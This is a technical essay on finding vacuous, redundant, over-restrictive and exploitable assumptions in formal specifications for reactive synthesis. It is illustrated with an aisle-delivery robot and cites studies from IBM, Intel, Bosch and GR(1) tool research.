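The best-known figure comes from IBM, where Beer and colleagues wrote in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design (quoted in Ball and Kupferman). They added that "vacuous passes always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. They were summarizing several years' experience, without a count of designs or formulas, and the figure covers only first runs, when models are most likely to be incomplete.

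Armoni and colleagues tested seven properties of Intel processors and found that four of them contained at least one part with no effect. In one of those four, 13 of the 22 stronger formulas passed. Two other properties had no vacuous parts, and the main model checker ran out of time on the last. The researchers chose these examples to show how long the checks take, so the counts do not estimate how common vacuity is. Checking one property took 737 seconds, and testing it for vacuity took another 11,017. For another property, the two figures were 1,936 and 2,051.

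At Intel, vacuity checks were most useful when engineers had simplified a model to make verification feasible and removed something important in the process. In one case, a wrong assumption about the environment held a signal constant.

Specifications can contain many redundant clauses, even when considered without a system. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block with 50 formulas, in which 9 of a set of 17 were redundant.

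The figure was much lower for industrial requirements that people had already reviewed. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) examined ten software components from Bosch, each with between 10 and 81 timed requirements. The paper illustrates vacuity with two requirements. Under the first, if a driver presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assistance function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds. Under the second, nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds. The two are consistent, but the first can never take effect.

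The tool treats each requirement as a ban on a sequence of phases, such as "button pressed for more than 5 seconds, then function off for more than 10 seconds". It builds automata with clocks and checks whether the system can ever reach the last phase that the requirement still permits. If it can't, the end of the requirement has no effect. The tool proved eight components free of this fault, ran out of memory on another, and found one vacuous requirement in the largest component.

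That requirement was for a car to begin recovering energy within a millisecond when the accelerator pedal value is 0 and the driver brakes. Another requirement put the pedal value "between 0 and 100", but the formalization excluded both endpoints, so the value could never be 0. More than 60 requirements separated the two, and a manual review had missed the conflict. Finding and fixing it took about 30 minutes. The engineers corrected the range and left the vacuous requirement unchanged. A vacuity core would have pointed them to the range requirement.

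Post and colleagues found only one vacuous requirement in nine analysable components, whereas two of the same researchers found timing conflicts in half of the Bosch sets they could analyse. Post and colleagues think that manual review removes most vacuities. The low count may also partly reflect their narrow definition, which only considers dropping phases, or a time limit, from the end of a requirement. A clause about a single moment, such as the one about the warning light, has no later phase to drop, so their tool would not report it.

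A component's size was a poor predictor of the time and memory the check needed. The component with 81 requirements took seconds in its original form, while the one that exhausted the memory had only 10. Some requirements shrink the space the tool has to search by excluding combinations of signals, and others multiply it.

Vacuity can also come from a mistake in a single formula. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalize requirements written in English. One requirement was that a vehicle's speed must go above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect, "at some time in the first 30 seconds, if the speed is above 100, then it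 stays above 100 for 20 seconds".

Every possible run satisfies that formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any time in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that time, so the implication holds. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it stays above 100 for the first 20, so the implication holds at the start. The respondent needed "and" in place of "if ... then". Fisman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a beginner wants an error signal to stay on forever once it is on, and writes G(error → (error U error)), where U is the "until" operator. This formula is also always true, because error U error holds whenever the error signal is on.

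Dokhanchi and colleagues built a checker that first tests whether the whole formula is contradictory or always true, then looks for redundant clauses, and then for subformulas that have no effect. A separate check looks for vacuous passes in test runs of the system. To avoid treating related numerical comparisons as independent signals, the checker splits the values into ranges that don't overlap, such as "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100". Based on preliminary results from a survey that was still running, the researchers conclude that errors are common even among users who know the logic.

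### When redundancy is harmless and when it misleads

A redundant clause cannot make a compliant system do anything wrong, and there can be good reasons to keep one. It may spell out a consequence that readers would otherwise have to work out, or it may become necessary again. Fisman and colleagues discuss a specification with two modes of operation. It has a clause for each mode that requires the same recurring event, and a third clause stating that the system is always in one of the modes. The three clauses can be simplified, but the specification's writers may prefer the longer version if they expect to refine the modes separately or add a third mode later.

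A redundant clause misleads people who count on it as a safeguard. A reviewer of the aisle robot's specification sees two protections: the robot stops for people, and a light warns them if it moves near them anyway. But a controller can satisfy the specification without using the light. If the brakes fail and the robot rolls towards somebody, it has already violated the ban on moving near people, and a controller that only has to satisfy the specification need not have a response ready.

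Designers can give a second layer an effect by tying it to something that can happen even when the controller obeys the ban on m. Suppose the robot has a sensor, v, that is true when its wheels are turning. The clause G((h ∧ v) → w) then requires the light whenever the wheels turn near a person. Since v is an input, it can be true even when the controller has ordered the robot to stand still, so the ban doesn't make the clause vacuous.

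The two venous-pressure requirements for Hall and Eiers's dialysis machine are a similar pair. One requires the machine to keep the pressure above its limit, which makes the other, about low pressure, vacuous. Deleting the low-pressure requirement would be a serious mistake, because it matters when the machine fails to keep the pressure up. It would be better to treat the pressure as an input and specify what the machine must do to keep it in range.

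For synthesis, Fisman and colleagues recommend always using the simpler specification, because it gives a smaller system in less time. This is good advice for the synthesizer's input but risky for the text that people maintain. Designers can keep the redundant clause in the text, mark it as redundant together with its core, and leave it out of the synthesizer's input. Heim and Dimitrova automate part of this. When their translation can show that the other requirements imply a clause, it uses that information to simplify the synthesis problem, so writers don't have to change the specification.

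### Dealing with false alarms

Many vacuity reports describe nothing wrong, so people often dismiss them. If a robot delivers infinitely often whether or not anyone asks, a tool will report that r has no effect in G(r → F d), although the designers may be happy with that behavior. Armoni and colleagues want tools to test every subformula and every occurrence, and let users decide which alerts to ignore. This asks a lot of users, because a single property can produce 13 alerts.

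The number of alarms also depends on which test the designers choose. Fisman and colleagues describe a looser test that reports any part whose replacement leaves the specification realizable, even if it changes the meaning. This can uncover real omissions, as when someone who writes "a request eventually leads to grant 1 or grant 2" learns that a system could provide just one of them, and realizes they wanted both. But if the aisle is assumed to be clear infinitely often, the test would also report r in G(r → F d), because a robot could make deliveries forever without any requests, which is a change the designers would not want.

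In 2013 Shoham Ben-David and Orna Kupferman proposed ranking the results by probability. Imagine a random trace in which a fair coin decides the value of every signal at every step, and work out how likely the witness is to hold on that trace. For the request clause, there are two possible witnesses:

- G ¬r, "no request ever arrives", holds for n steps with probability 1/2ⁿ, so on an infinite trace its probability is 0.
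- GF d, "the robot delivers infinitely often", has probability 1, because the chance of n steps without a delivery also shrinks to 0, no matter where one starts counting.

A system that satisfies an unlikely witness has some unusual structure that needs explaining, so G ¬r ranks first and GF d last. This ranking matches most people's intuition that a request button that never works is more worrying than a robot that delivers too often.

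Many witnesses have probability 0 on infinite traces, including G ¬r and the warning light's witness, G ¬(h ∧ m). They can be distinguished by computing their probabilities over a fixed number of steps. Over 10 steps, the probability is about 0.1% for G ¬r and 5.6% for G ¬(h ∧ m), since three of the four combinations of h and m satisfy ¬(h ∧ m) at each step.

The ranking measures only surprise, so it can flag a result that the designers intended. For example, G ¬(h ∧ m) ranks as alarming on an infinite trace, but the designers caused it deliberately by banning movement near people. In a patching loop, they can reduce such alarms by comparing the results before and after each edit. If an edit only adds guarantees, the old redundancies remain, so the tool can omit the old alerts and list only the clauses that the latest patch made redundant. After the ban, that list would contain only the warning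 clause, and the designers would see it while they still remembered why they had added the ban.

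## Checking that added assumptions have not made the task trivial

When a patch makes a specification unrealizable, designers can weaken a guarantee or add an assumption. Weakening a guarantee means giving up something somebody asked for. Adding an assumption causes no problems until the robot meets an environment that breaks it, so designers tend to prefer assumptions, and GF ¬h was a reasonable one for the aisle robot. But a realizability check doesn't distinguish good assumptions from bad ones. It passes whether the winning strategy meets the guarantees or wins only because an assumption is broken. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* counts both kinds of strategy as correct but calls correctness in this sense "a very incomplete notion of what is desirable in a system".

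### Assumptions that leave the robot with nothing to do

Take the unrealizable version of the aisle robot, with its two original guarantees, the patch G(h → ¬m) and no assumptions. One designer believes that people always call the robot from a button inside the aisle, and adds:

- G(r → h): requests come from a person in the aisle.

The specification stays unrealizable, because whoever presses the button can remain there. A colleague reads the counterstrategy, in which somebody does exactly that, and adds:

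- G ¬(r ∧ h): no request is taken while the aisle is occupied.

The check now passes. But the two assumptions together imply G ¬r, "no request ever comes", because a request would need the aisle to be occupied and empty at the same step. A robot that never moves therefore satisfies the whole specification. When somebody presses the real button, that first request breaks an assumption, and the robot has no obligations from then on.

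The assumption G ¬(r ∧ h) would have been enough without G(r → h). Every request would then arrive while the aisle is clear, so the robot, which reads its inputs before acting, could move and deliver in the same step.

The word "taken" also hides a mistake, since r is an input and the robot doesn't control its value. If the designers mean that the robot turns down requests while somebody is in the aisle, they are describing the robot's behavior and should change the guarantee to G((r ∧ ¬h) → F d). If G(r → h) also holds, the robot turns down every request. This specification is no more useful, but a reviewer is more likely to notice the problem because it is in the clause about deliveries.

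Suppose we also assume GF r, "requests keep coming". No environment can satisfy all three assumptions, so every robot meets the specification. Checking whether the assumptions are satisfiable detects this fault. It doesn't detect the fault in the original two assumptions, because a trace without requests satisfies both. To find that fault, designers can add F r, the scenario in which a request arrives, and check satisfiability again. They can do the same for every other situation the robot is meant to handle. The vacuity test also works, because the two assumptions imply G ¬r, which shows that d has no effect in G(r → F d).

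Designers who replay recorded traces against new guarantees can also replay them against new assumptions, which takes even less effort. In the trace that prompted the first patch, for example, a request arrives at step 0 with nobody in the aisle, which contradicts G(r → h). But a finite recording can never refute an assumption like GF ¬h, because the aisle might still clear later.

### Assumptions that the robot can break

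Now go back to the version with the patch G(h → ¬m) and the assumption GF ¬h, which is realizable for good reasons. The robot gets a horn, s, to call people to collect their deliveries, and the designers add two more assumptions:

- G(m → X ¬h): people stay out of the aisle in the step after the robot moves.
- G(s → X h): a person comes in the step after the horn sounds.

The three assumptions are satisfiable together, including when a request arrives. But when the robot reads that the aisle is clear, it can move and sound the horn at the same time. The assumptions then require the aisle to be both empty and occupied at the next step, so at least one of them fails whatever people do. The robot can then park permanently, leaving requests outstanding.

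GR(1)'s stricter reading of assumptions, described earlier, rules out some ways of forcing a violation, but not this one. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, the system could force a violation by switching an output off for two rounds, but its own guarantees forbid that, so the specification is unrealizable under the strict reading. The aisle robot, however, breaks no guarantee by moving through a clear aisle with its horn on.

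The robot can also break GF ¬h by sounding the horn at every step, because a person must then be in the aisle at every later step. The version with the second patch, G(h → X ¬m), was unrealizable under GF ¬h. If the designers add G(s → X h), that version becomes realizable by a controller that stands still and sounds its horn forever.

A single assumption can make the task trivial. G(h → ¬m) is a sensible guarantee, but if somebody enters it as an assumption by mistake, it means that nobody will be in the aisle when the robot moves. The robot can violate this assumption by moving while someone is there, and it then no longer has to meet its guarantees.

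### Well-separation

The Spectra Tools user guide calls assumptions well-separated if no system can force the environment to violate them from any reachable state. Conner and colleagues describe how to check this with the ordinary realizability algorithm. The tool replaces all the guarantees with GF false, a recurring guarantee that the system can never meet, so the system can win only if the environment breaks an assumption. If the system can win from at least one state that the environment can reach under its assumptions, the assumptions are not well-separated. With GF ¬h as the only assumption, people can leave the aisle whatever the robot does, so the robot cannot win from any state and the assumption is well-separated.

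The result also shows whether the system can force a violation from the start, however the environment begins, or only from some later state, and whether the broken assumption concerns the initial state, a single step or a recurring event. A tool can then reduce the assumptions to a core, just as it can for unrealizability.

The next table compares the checks on the aisle robot's sets of assumptions. In every row, the guarantees are the original two and G(h → ¬m).

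| Assumptions | Realizable | Assumptions satisfiable | Satisfiable with F r | Well-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF ¬h | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G(r → h), G ¬(r ∧ h) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| G(r → h), G ¬(r ∧ h), GF r | Yes | No | No | No |
| GF ¬h, G(m → X ¬h), G(s → X h) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The assumptions in the last row have two cores. One is G(s → X h) with G(m → X ¬h), and the other is G(s → X h) with GF ¬h. Both contain G(s → X h), so the designers should change that one. Replacing it with G(s → F h), "a person comes eventually", would remove both cores but create another, because the robot can sound the horn once in a clear aisle and then keep moving. Each movement keeps people out for one more step, so nobody ever comes. G(s → F(h ∨ m)), "a person comes eventually unless the robot moves", works. If the robot stands still, somebody can step in and leave again, and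 if it moves, the assumption holds anyway.

Because the check discards the guarantees, it would report the horn problem even if a guarantee forbade moving and sounding the horn together. The problem would then be harmless in the current version, but it would return if somebody later removed that guarantee.

The user guide shows the same faults in five assumptions about a forklift. One assumption is that the forklift finds a station infinitely often. Another is that its station sensor keeps the same reading while the forklift stands still. These two form a core, because the forklift can stop between stations and never find one again. The other three are that the cargo sensor detects cargo after a drop, nothing after a lift, and nothing after the forklift backs up. The forklift can therefore force a contradiction by dropping its cargo while backing up.

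Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, tested 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation is common. It is also easy to miss because the synthesizer still returns a controller, and designers may not notice the problem until they watch the controller run. Several tools now include a check. Spectra can display a strategy that forces the environment to violate its assumptions, and MTSA's *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis* documents a command that tests whether the environment can achieve its assumptions against any controller. *Performance heuristics for GR(1) realizability checking* (2025) includes ways to speed up the analysis.

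A failed check doesn't always mean the controller is bad. In Conner and colleagues' robot pipeline, the result is only diagnostic, and the software blocks deployment only if a later audit finds a defect in the controller itself. That is reasonable for one controller, but the next run of the synthesizer may produce a different controller from the same specification.

### Controllers that do not exploit their assumptions

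Another approach keeps the assumptions and restricts the synthesizer instead. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) adds to the usual definition of winning the condition that, at every point in a play, the environment still has some way to continue that satisfies its recurring assumptions. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) synthesize controllers that do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions. They also present fast heuristics for detecting non-well-separation.

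With only the first patch, the aisle robot has a kind controller, which waits for a clear aisle, delivers and never uses the horn. With both patches, GF ¬h and G(s → X h), no kind controller exists. It would have to let people clear the aisle infinitely often, but they could clear it for just one step at a time, which is never long enough for the robot to move. So if a specification is realizable but has no kind controller, the system can win only by interfering with an assumption.

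Requiring the robot to be kind doesn't guard against assumptions that rule out every request, because a robot that never moves doesn't stop anyone from doing anything and so counts as kind.

### Repairs that a program proposes

Programs can also generate the missing assumptions. The method in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* works as follows:

1. It computes a counterstrategy and treats it as a graph of states.
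2. It looks for facts that hold on every run through the graph, such as that every run eventually visits a certain state, or eventually stays within a certain group of states.
3. It expresses these facts in terms of inputs that the designer has selected.
4. It negates each fact to get a candidate assumption. An environment that keeps this assumption cannot follow the counterstrategy.
5. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, adds one of the others and checks realizability. If the check fails, it computes a new counterstrategy and repeats the process up to a chosen depth.

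For the aisle robot with its first patch and no assumptions, a simple counterstrategy has a person make a request from the aisle at step 0 and stay there forever without making another. The method can then derive these candidates, among others:

| Fact about every run | Candidate assumption | Consequence for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| F r | G ¬r: no request ever comes. | It never has to move. |
| F h | G ¬h: nobody ever enters the aisle. | The patch never applies. |
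| F(r ∧ h) | G ¬(r ∧ h): no request comes while the aisle is occupied. | It can deliver at the moment of each request. |
| FG h | GF ¬h: the aisle is clear infinitely often. | It can wait for a clear aisle and deliver. |

All four make the specification realizable and are satisfiable and well-separated, so neither a satisfiability check nor a well-separation check would reject G ¬r. The consistency filter in the last step removes only contradictions.

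Alur, Moarref and Topcu's examples include repairs of this kind. In a protocol for granting requests, two of the suggested repairs imply that the environment never uses its "clear" signal. In another experiment, they took the specification of a bus arbiter and deleted the assumption that the slave devices are ready infinitely often. Their method recovered this assumption, but also proposed a repair under which one bus request signal stays off from the second step onwards.

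As two further safeguards, the method generates the weakest assumption of each form for the selected inputs and lets a person choose among the results. Selecting fewer inputs gives shorter formulas but can make them much stronger. For the aisle robot, selecting r and h yields G ¬(r ∧ h), while selecting r alone yields G ¬r. An earlier method by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues makes the assumption as weak as possible without limiting its form, but it produces an automaton that people may struggle to read.

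Human judgement is still needed when every candidate looks sensible as a formula. Alur and his co-authors try their method on a three-floor lift like the one described earlier, which gets stuck if nobody presses a button. The method finds two usable repairs. One assumes that somebody presses a button infinitely often, and the other that somebody presses one after every step without a request. They prefer the first, as most people would, but only because they know how people use lifts.

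Repeated repairs can accumulate as patches do. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, point out that these searches keep adding assumptions and never remove one that a later assumption has made redundant. Their example is a version of the protocol with the "clear" signal, in which the system must infinitely often grant a request while its "valid" output is on, but must turn "valid" off whenever "clear" is on. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) describes a search that derives candidate assumptions from a logical explanation of why a counterstrategy defeats the guarantees. In this example, that search first adds the assumption that "clear" is off infinitely often. The environment can still win by turning "clear" on after any step at which "valid" was off, so the search adds a second assumption, that "clear" stays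 off in the step after "valid" is off. The second assumption is enough by itself, but the search returns both.

Cavezza and colleagues address this by recording which assumptions exclude which counterstrategies. After each addition, their program removes any assumption whose counterstrategies the others already exclude. On standard benchmarks, it consistently found shorter repairs, some of which the existing methods had not found in the same time. But sufficient repairs were sparser among the minimal sets, so the researchers also propose a hybrid search that finds a solution sooner.

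A minimal repair can still describe the world poorly. "Valid" is an output, so under the remaining assumption the controller can stop its clients from using "clear" by keeping "valid" off. The clients can always comply, so the assumption is well-separated, but nothing makes them do so. Someone who knows the clients has to judge whether they will.

*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two algorithms that avoid building the counterstrategy state by state. The first can suggest many different repairs but may miss a repair that exists, while the second always finds a repair if there is one but suggests only one. Designers who want to avoid a trivial repair probably benefit more from the first, since it can give them several to compare, and they can use the second when the first finds none.

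### Removing assumptions that realizability does not need

Some assumptions make no difference to realizability. Rafi Shalom and Shahar Maoz study these in *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability and Why Should I Care?* (2023). They matter partly because the environment can release the system from its obligations by violating an assumption. If the specification is realizable without a given assumption, designers can drop it and get a controller whose guarantees hold in more environments.

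Designers can find a minimal set of assumptions by deleting them one at a time, as in the search for contradictory clauses, but checking realizability after each deletion. For the robot with G(r → h) and G ¬(r ∧ h), this removes G(r → h) and keeps G ¬(r ∧ h), so requests can arrive again.

The order of removal matters. If a specification assumes both GF ¬h and G ¬h, a designer who tries to remove GF ¬h first will succeed, because G ¬h implies it, and will be left with the assumption that nobody ever enters the aisle. It is better to try removing the strongest and least plausible assumptions first.

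The deletion procedure can also keep a harmful assumption. In the version with both patches, the specification is unrealizable without G(s → X h), so the procedure marks that assumption as necessary, even though the robot needs it only to force the environment to violate its assumptions. Designers should check well-separation before they trust the label. Conversely, an assumption that is not needed for realizability may still be worth keeping if it is true of the environment and permits a simpler or faster controller.

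### Asking for a controller with more to show

Even with good assumptions, a synthesized controller may satisfy its specification vacuously, for example by ignoring requests and delivering whenever the aisle is clear. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021) conjecture in *Vacuity in synthesis* that a system satisfying its specification non-vacuously is likely to be closer to what its user wanted. For each signal in the specification, they require the system to have at least one "interesting witness", a run on which that signal matters. For G(r → F d), this could be a run on which requests stop and deliveries stop too.

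LTL clauses describe every run, so they cannot require that a particular kind of run exists. Bloem and colleagues therefore extend their synthesizer to accept "some run" conditions as well as "every run" ones. The tool fixes the number of states and uses a constraint solver to search for transitions and outputs that meet both. For each witness, the solver must mark a path in the system and number its states so that the numbers fall until the path reaches a state that counts as progress towards the witness. The numbers can't fall forever, so the path must reach such states again and again.

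The running example is an arbiter with two kinds of request and two grants that must never be on at the same time. The smallest solution alternates between the grants regardless of the requests. The next solution can hold either grant indefinitely, so the requests affect what it does.

The user can then ask for a system that keeps all the existing witnesses and adds at least one more. Some specifications have a single best system, and others have several that cannot be compared. Some allow endless improvements, so the user has to decide when to stop.

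To test the method, Bloem and colleagues took complete published specifications, deleted parts of them and synthesized systems from the rest. These systems satisfied the original specifications, including the deleted parts. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about users' intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no industrial users of synthesis to ask.

The method also gives some protection against bad assumptions. If a specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees", only a run on which the assumptions hold can show that deliveries matter. When the assumptions rule out all requests, no such run exists, and the failed search alerts the designers. The search also fails if the controller forces the environment to violate the assumptions on every run. But the method requires only one suitable run for each signal, so a controller could still pass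 if it delivers properly on a few runs and forces a violation on all the others.

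## Checking that the intended behaviour is still allowed

With the patch G(h → ¬m) and the assumption GF ¬h, the aisle robot's specification passes every check so far. But the designers also want the robot to back away when a person steps in front of it. The patch forbids all movement while h is true, so the robot stays in the person's way.

If the robot is blocking the only way out, the person can't leave, so h stays true and the robot never moves again. In that case, the patch that made the assumption GF ¬h necessary also makes it false in the real aisle. The well-separation check can't detect this because no clause encodes the fact that a stationary robot can trap somebody.

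To find over-restriction, designers have to compare the clauses with examples of the behaviour they wanted, rather than with one another as in the earlier checks.

### Keeping wanted and unwanted traces

The simplest method is to keep a set of traces, label each one as wanted or unwanted, and test them all after every patch. When a wanted trace fails, the testing program can report which clause it violates. If the trace is a finite prefix followed by a loop that repeats forever, the program can evaluate each clause on it directly. If the trace is a finite recording or leaves some signals unspecified, the program can use a satisfiability solver to check whether the trace can be completed in a way that satisfies every clause.

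Here are five examples for the aisle robot. In each of them, any request eventually gets its delivery.

| Example | Wanted? | Original two guarantees | With G(h → ¬m) | With G(h → X ¬m) as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers at once in a clear aisle | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Delivers in the second clear step after a person leaves | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Backs away from a person who steps in | Yes | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
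| Drives at a person | No | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sets off in the first clear step | No | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Backing away from a person and driving towards one get the same result in every column, because h and m are true at the same step in both cases. No rewording of the clauses can distinguish the two using only these four signals. The designers need a new output, b, which is true when the robot moves away from the person. They can then relax the first patch to G((h ∧ m) → b), and the second in the same way.

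Delivering requires only m, so the robot may now deliver while backing away from someone. It could even meet the original guarantees and the relaxed first patch without the assumption GF ¬h, by reversing and delivering whenever a request arrives from an occupied aisle. The designers should add such a run to the unwanted traces and forbid it with G(b → ¬d).

Adding the signal b also means updating the old examples, because the recorded runs contain no value for it and somebody has to work out which way the robot was going in each one. The examples also cover only situations that somebody thought of or happened to record. If nobody had thought of a person stuck behind the robot, every wanted trace would still pass.

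### Accepted traces that no robot can bring about

A specification can accept a trace that no correct system can produce. Suppose people complain that the robot sounds its horn, s, in an empty aisle. The designers add G(s → X h), "a person comes in the step after the horn sounds", this time as a guarantee. A wanted trace in which the horn sounds and somebody comes in the next step to collect a parcel satisfies every clause. But the robot can't make anybody come, so it can never sound its horn if it must satisfy the specification in every environment. The specification is still realizable because no clause requires the horn to sound.

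A tool can detect this by comparing the trace with the winning states that the realizability check computes. If the trace meets all the clauses and every state along it is winning, some compliant robot can produce it. That robot follows the trace until the environment deviates from it, then switches to a winning strategy. If the trace enters a state that is not winning, no compliant robot will enter that state. The horn trace fails at the step where s is true, because the environment can respond by leaving the aisle empty.

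### Asking whether something can ever happen

Scenario queries, which exposed hidden conflicts earlier, can also check that intended behaviour is still allowed, and they take less effort than complete traces. For example, the solver finds that the query F(h ∧ m), "the robot moves near a person at some time", contradicts the specification. The unsatisfiable core consists of the query and G(h → ¬m).

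A negative answer rules out the event on every possible trace. A positive answer only means that the event occurs on at least one trace, which may be of no practical use. F d passes even if the robot can make a delivery only once, and F s passes even though no compliant robot can sound its horn.

Designers can also synthesize a controller and step through it, choosing the inputs and watching the outputs. The specification permits any bad behaviour they see, but it may also permit good behaviour they never see, because the synthesizer returns only one of many compliant controllers. For example, after relaxing the patch to allow backing away, the designers may again get a robot that stands still. To ensure that the robot makes way, they have to require it, for instance with G(h → F(b ∨ ¬h)), which means that whenever a person is in the aisle, the robot eventually backs away or the person leaves.

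### Exploring a controller systematically

Even a small controller has too many states to step through one by one. *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration* (Ma'ayan, Maoz and Rozi, 2022) applies a method from software testing called combinatorial coverage. It relies on the observation that many defects depend on only a few features at once, so a small test suite that covers every pair of values can reveal them.

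The tool by Ma'ayan and colleagues generates scenarios, which are sequences of inputs that satisfy the assumptions, together with the controller's responses. At each step it looks for a next state that adds many uncovered pairs. When no next state adds any, it computes a path to a state that does. A person then watches and judges the scenarios. The researchers stress that a program can't do this, because there is no formal model of what the engineers meant.

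In the running example, a robot carries boxes to one corner of a grid. The controller has more than 8,000 reachable states and 342 reachable pairs of values. The tool covered all the pairs with 21 scenarios and 46 states. One scenario showed the robot dropping a box in the wrong place, because the specification had "and" where its writers meant "or". Another showed the robot carrying a box at top speed. In the example, this makes the box fall off, which the writers hadn't known.

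To measure how well the method finds defects, the researchers removed one non-redundant safety guarantee at a time from seven specifications, synthesized a controller without it, and checked whether the scenarios reached a state that violated the missing guarantee. The mutation score is the share of removed guarantees for which the scenarios reached such a state. The researchers compared the tool's scenarios with random ones containing the same number of states.

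| Specification | Pairwise scenarios | Random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Airport shuttle | 92.7% | 77.3% |
| Road junction | 71.4% | 21.4% |
| Robotic arm | 86.2% | 92.4% |
| Simple vehicle | 84.5% | 52.5% |
| IBM buffer, size 5 | 83.1% | 53.1% |
| IBM buffer, size 10 | 89.0% | 39.7% |
| IBM buffer, size 20 | 92.8% | 17.0% |

The averages are 85.7% and 50.5%, which gives the 1.7-fold improvement the paper reports. Random scenarios did slightly better on the robotic arm and much worse as the buffer grew. Generating the scenarios took from under a second to about 20 minutes.

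Ten pairs of students also tried the tool. They first spent three weeks specifying a road junction with cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, and submitted versions they considered correct. All of them had tested their work with random simulations, and some had written special scenarios for rare cases. When they checked their specifications again with the tool, nine of the ten pairs found bugs they had missed. One pair saw a car turn across a crossing that pedestrians were using, because they had confused the variables for two lanes. Another found that cars could collide if the junction started in its "freeze" mode, and added an assumption to deal with it. No comparison group took a second look without the tool, so the second look itself may explain some of the bugs found.

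These results concern specifications that allow too much. Every mutant lacks a guarantee, and the bugs the paper describes in detail are things a controller did but shouldn't have done. When a specification is too restrictive, the problem is missing behaviour. The tool covers only combinations that the controller can reach, so it would never show the aisle robot moving near a person and would still report full coverage.

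Designers could extend this idea by listing the pairs of values that never occur. The aisle robot's four signals have 24 pairs of values. Under the original guarantees and G(h → ¬m), three of them are impossible: delivering without moving, moving near a person, and delivering near a person. This list is short enough for someone to check whether each pair should be impossible. If the list comes from a controller, a satisfiability query for each missing pair shows whether the specification excludes it or only the controller avoids it.

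### Counting what a patch removes

Designers can also measure how much behaviour a patch removes. With no patches, h and m have four possible combinations at each step, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences over ten steps. G(h → ¬m) excludes one combination at every step and leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Adding G(h → X ¬m) leaves 17,711, so the second patch removes about 70% of the sequences the first allowed.

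The last figure comes from a recurrence. Let aₙ be the number of n-step sequences that meet both patches. At each step there are three possibilities: a person, a movement, or neither. Adding any of these to the sequences of n − 1 steps gives 3aₙ₋₁ candidates. The second patch excludes those in which a movement directly follows a person. There is one of them for every sequence of n − 1 steps that ends with a person. Since a person can appear after any sequence of n − 2 steps, there are aₙ₋₂ such sequences, and therefore

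aₙ = 3aₙ₋₁ − aₙ₋₂.

Starting from a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 3, this gives 8, 21, 55, 144, 377, 987, 2,584, 6,765 and 17,711. For long sequences, each step multiplies the count by about 2.618, which is (3 + √5)/2, the larger solution of x² = 3x − 1.

This growth factor determines the numerical measure in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*. For clauses about single steps, the measure is the logarithm of the growth factor, and the base is the number of possible combinations (four here). A higher value means the specification is weaker, so it allows more behaviours.

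| Patches | Ten-step sequences | Growth factor | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 4 | 1 |
| G(h → ¬m) | 59,049 | 3 | 0.792 |
| Both | 17,711 | 2.618 | 0.694 |

The weakness values depend on which signals designers include. If they include r and d without constraining them, G(h → ¬m) allows 12 of 16 combinations and its weakness rises to 0.896. Designers should therefore compare versions over the same signals.

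Adding a recurring clause such as GF ¬h doesn't change the count, because the aisle can still clear after any ten steps. The paper therefore adds a second number to measure the traces that recurring clauses exclude. Given G(h → ¬m), the clause GF ¬h excludes traces on which a person eventually stays in the aisle for ever. From then on only one combination of h and m is possible, so the second number is 0. GF m excludes traces on which the robot eventually stops for ever, which leaves two combinations and gives 0.5. GF m is therefore more restrictive by this measure.

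The weakness measure still fails to distinguish some requirements when one strictly implies the other. "The robot is always stopped" allows one ten-step sequence of values of m, and "once the robot stops, it stays stopped" allows 11. Both have weakness 0 because neither count grows exponentially. The measure does reliably distinguish two step clauses when one strictly implies the other and the weaker one always lets the system return to a point where everything possible at the start is possible again.

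A more serious limit is that the count doesn't show whether the right traces survived. G(h → m), under which the robot must move whenever a person is in the aisle, also leaves exactly 59,049 sequences. In the paper's lift example, one assumption is that nobody presses the button on the first floor, and another is that the alarm never sounds. Their first numbers are 0.3694 and 0.3746. The first assumption removes every trip to that floor, which is wanted behaviour, while the second removes only runs that end with the lift stopped. The ranking agrees with what people would prefer, but the two numbers are very close and don't measure how serious each loss is. A large drop after a patch that was supposed to cover a rare case is a good reason to look at examples, but important behaviour can be lost even when the drop is small.

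### Penalties that make inaction the best choice

Designers who train a robot by reinforcement learning can replace each clause of the specification with a penalty. Penalties can't formally contradict one another, since every behaviour gets a score, but a robot that does nothing may get the best score.

Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and standing still earns 0. The designers add a penalty after each incident. The chances in the table are as low as careful driving can make them.

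| Penalty | Size | Chance per delivery | Expected cost | Expected score per delivery so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 0 | 10 |
| Passing close to a person | 20 | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Setting off too soon | 15 | 20% | 3 | 5 |
| Blocking the aisle | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sounding the horn | 3 | 100% | 3 | −0.5 |

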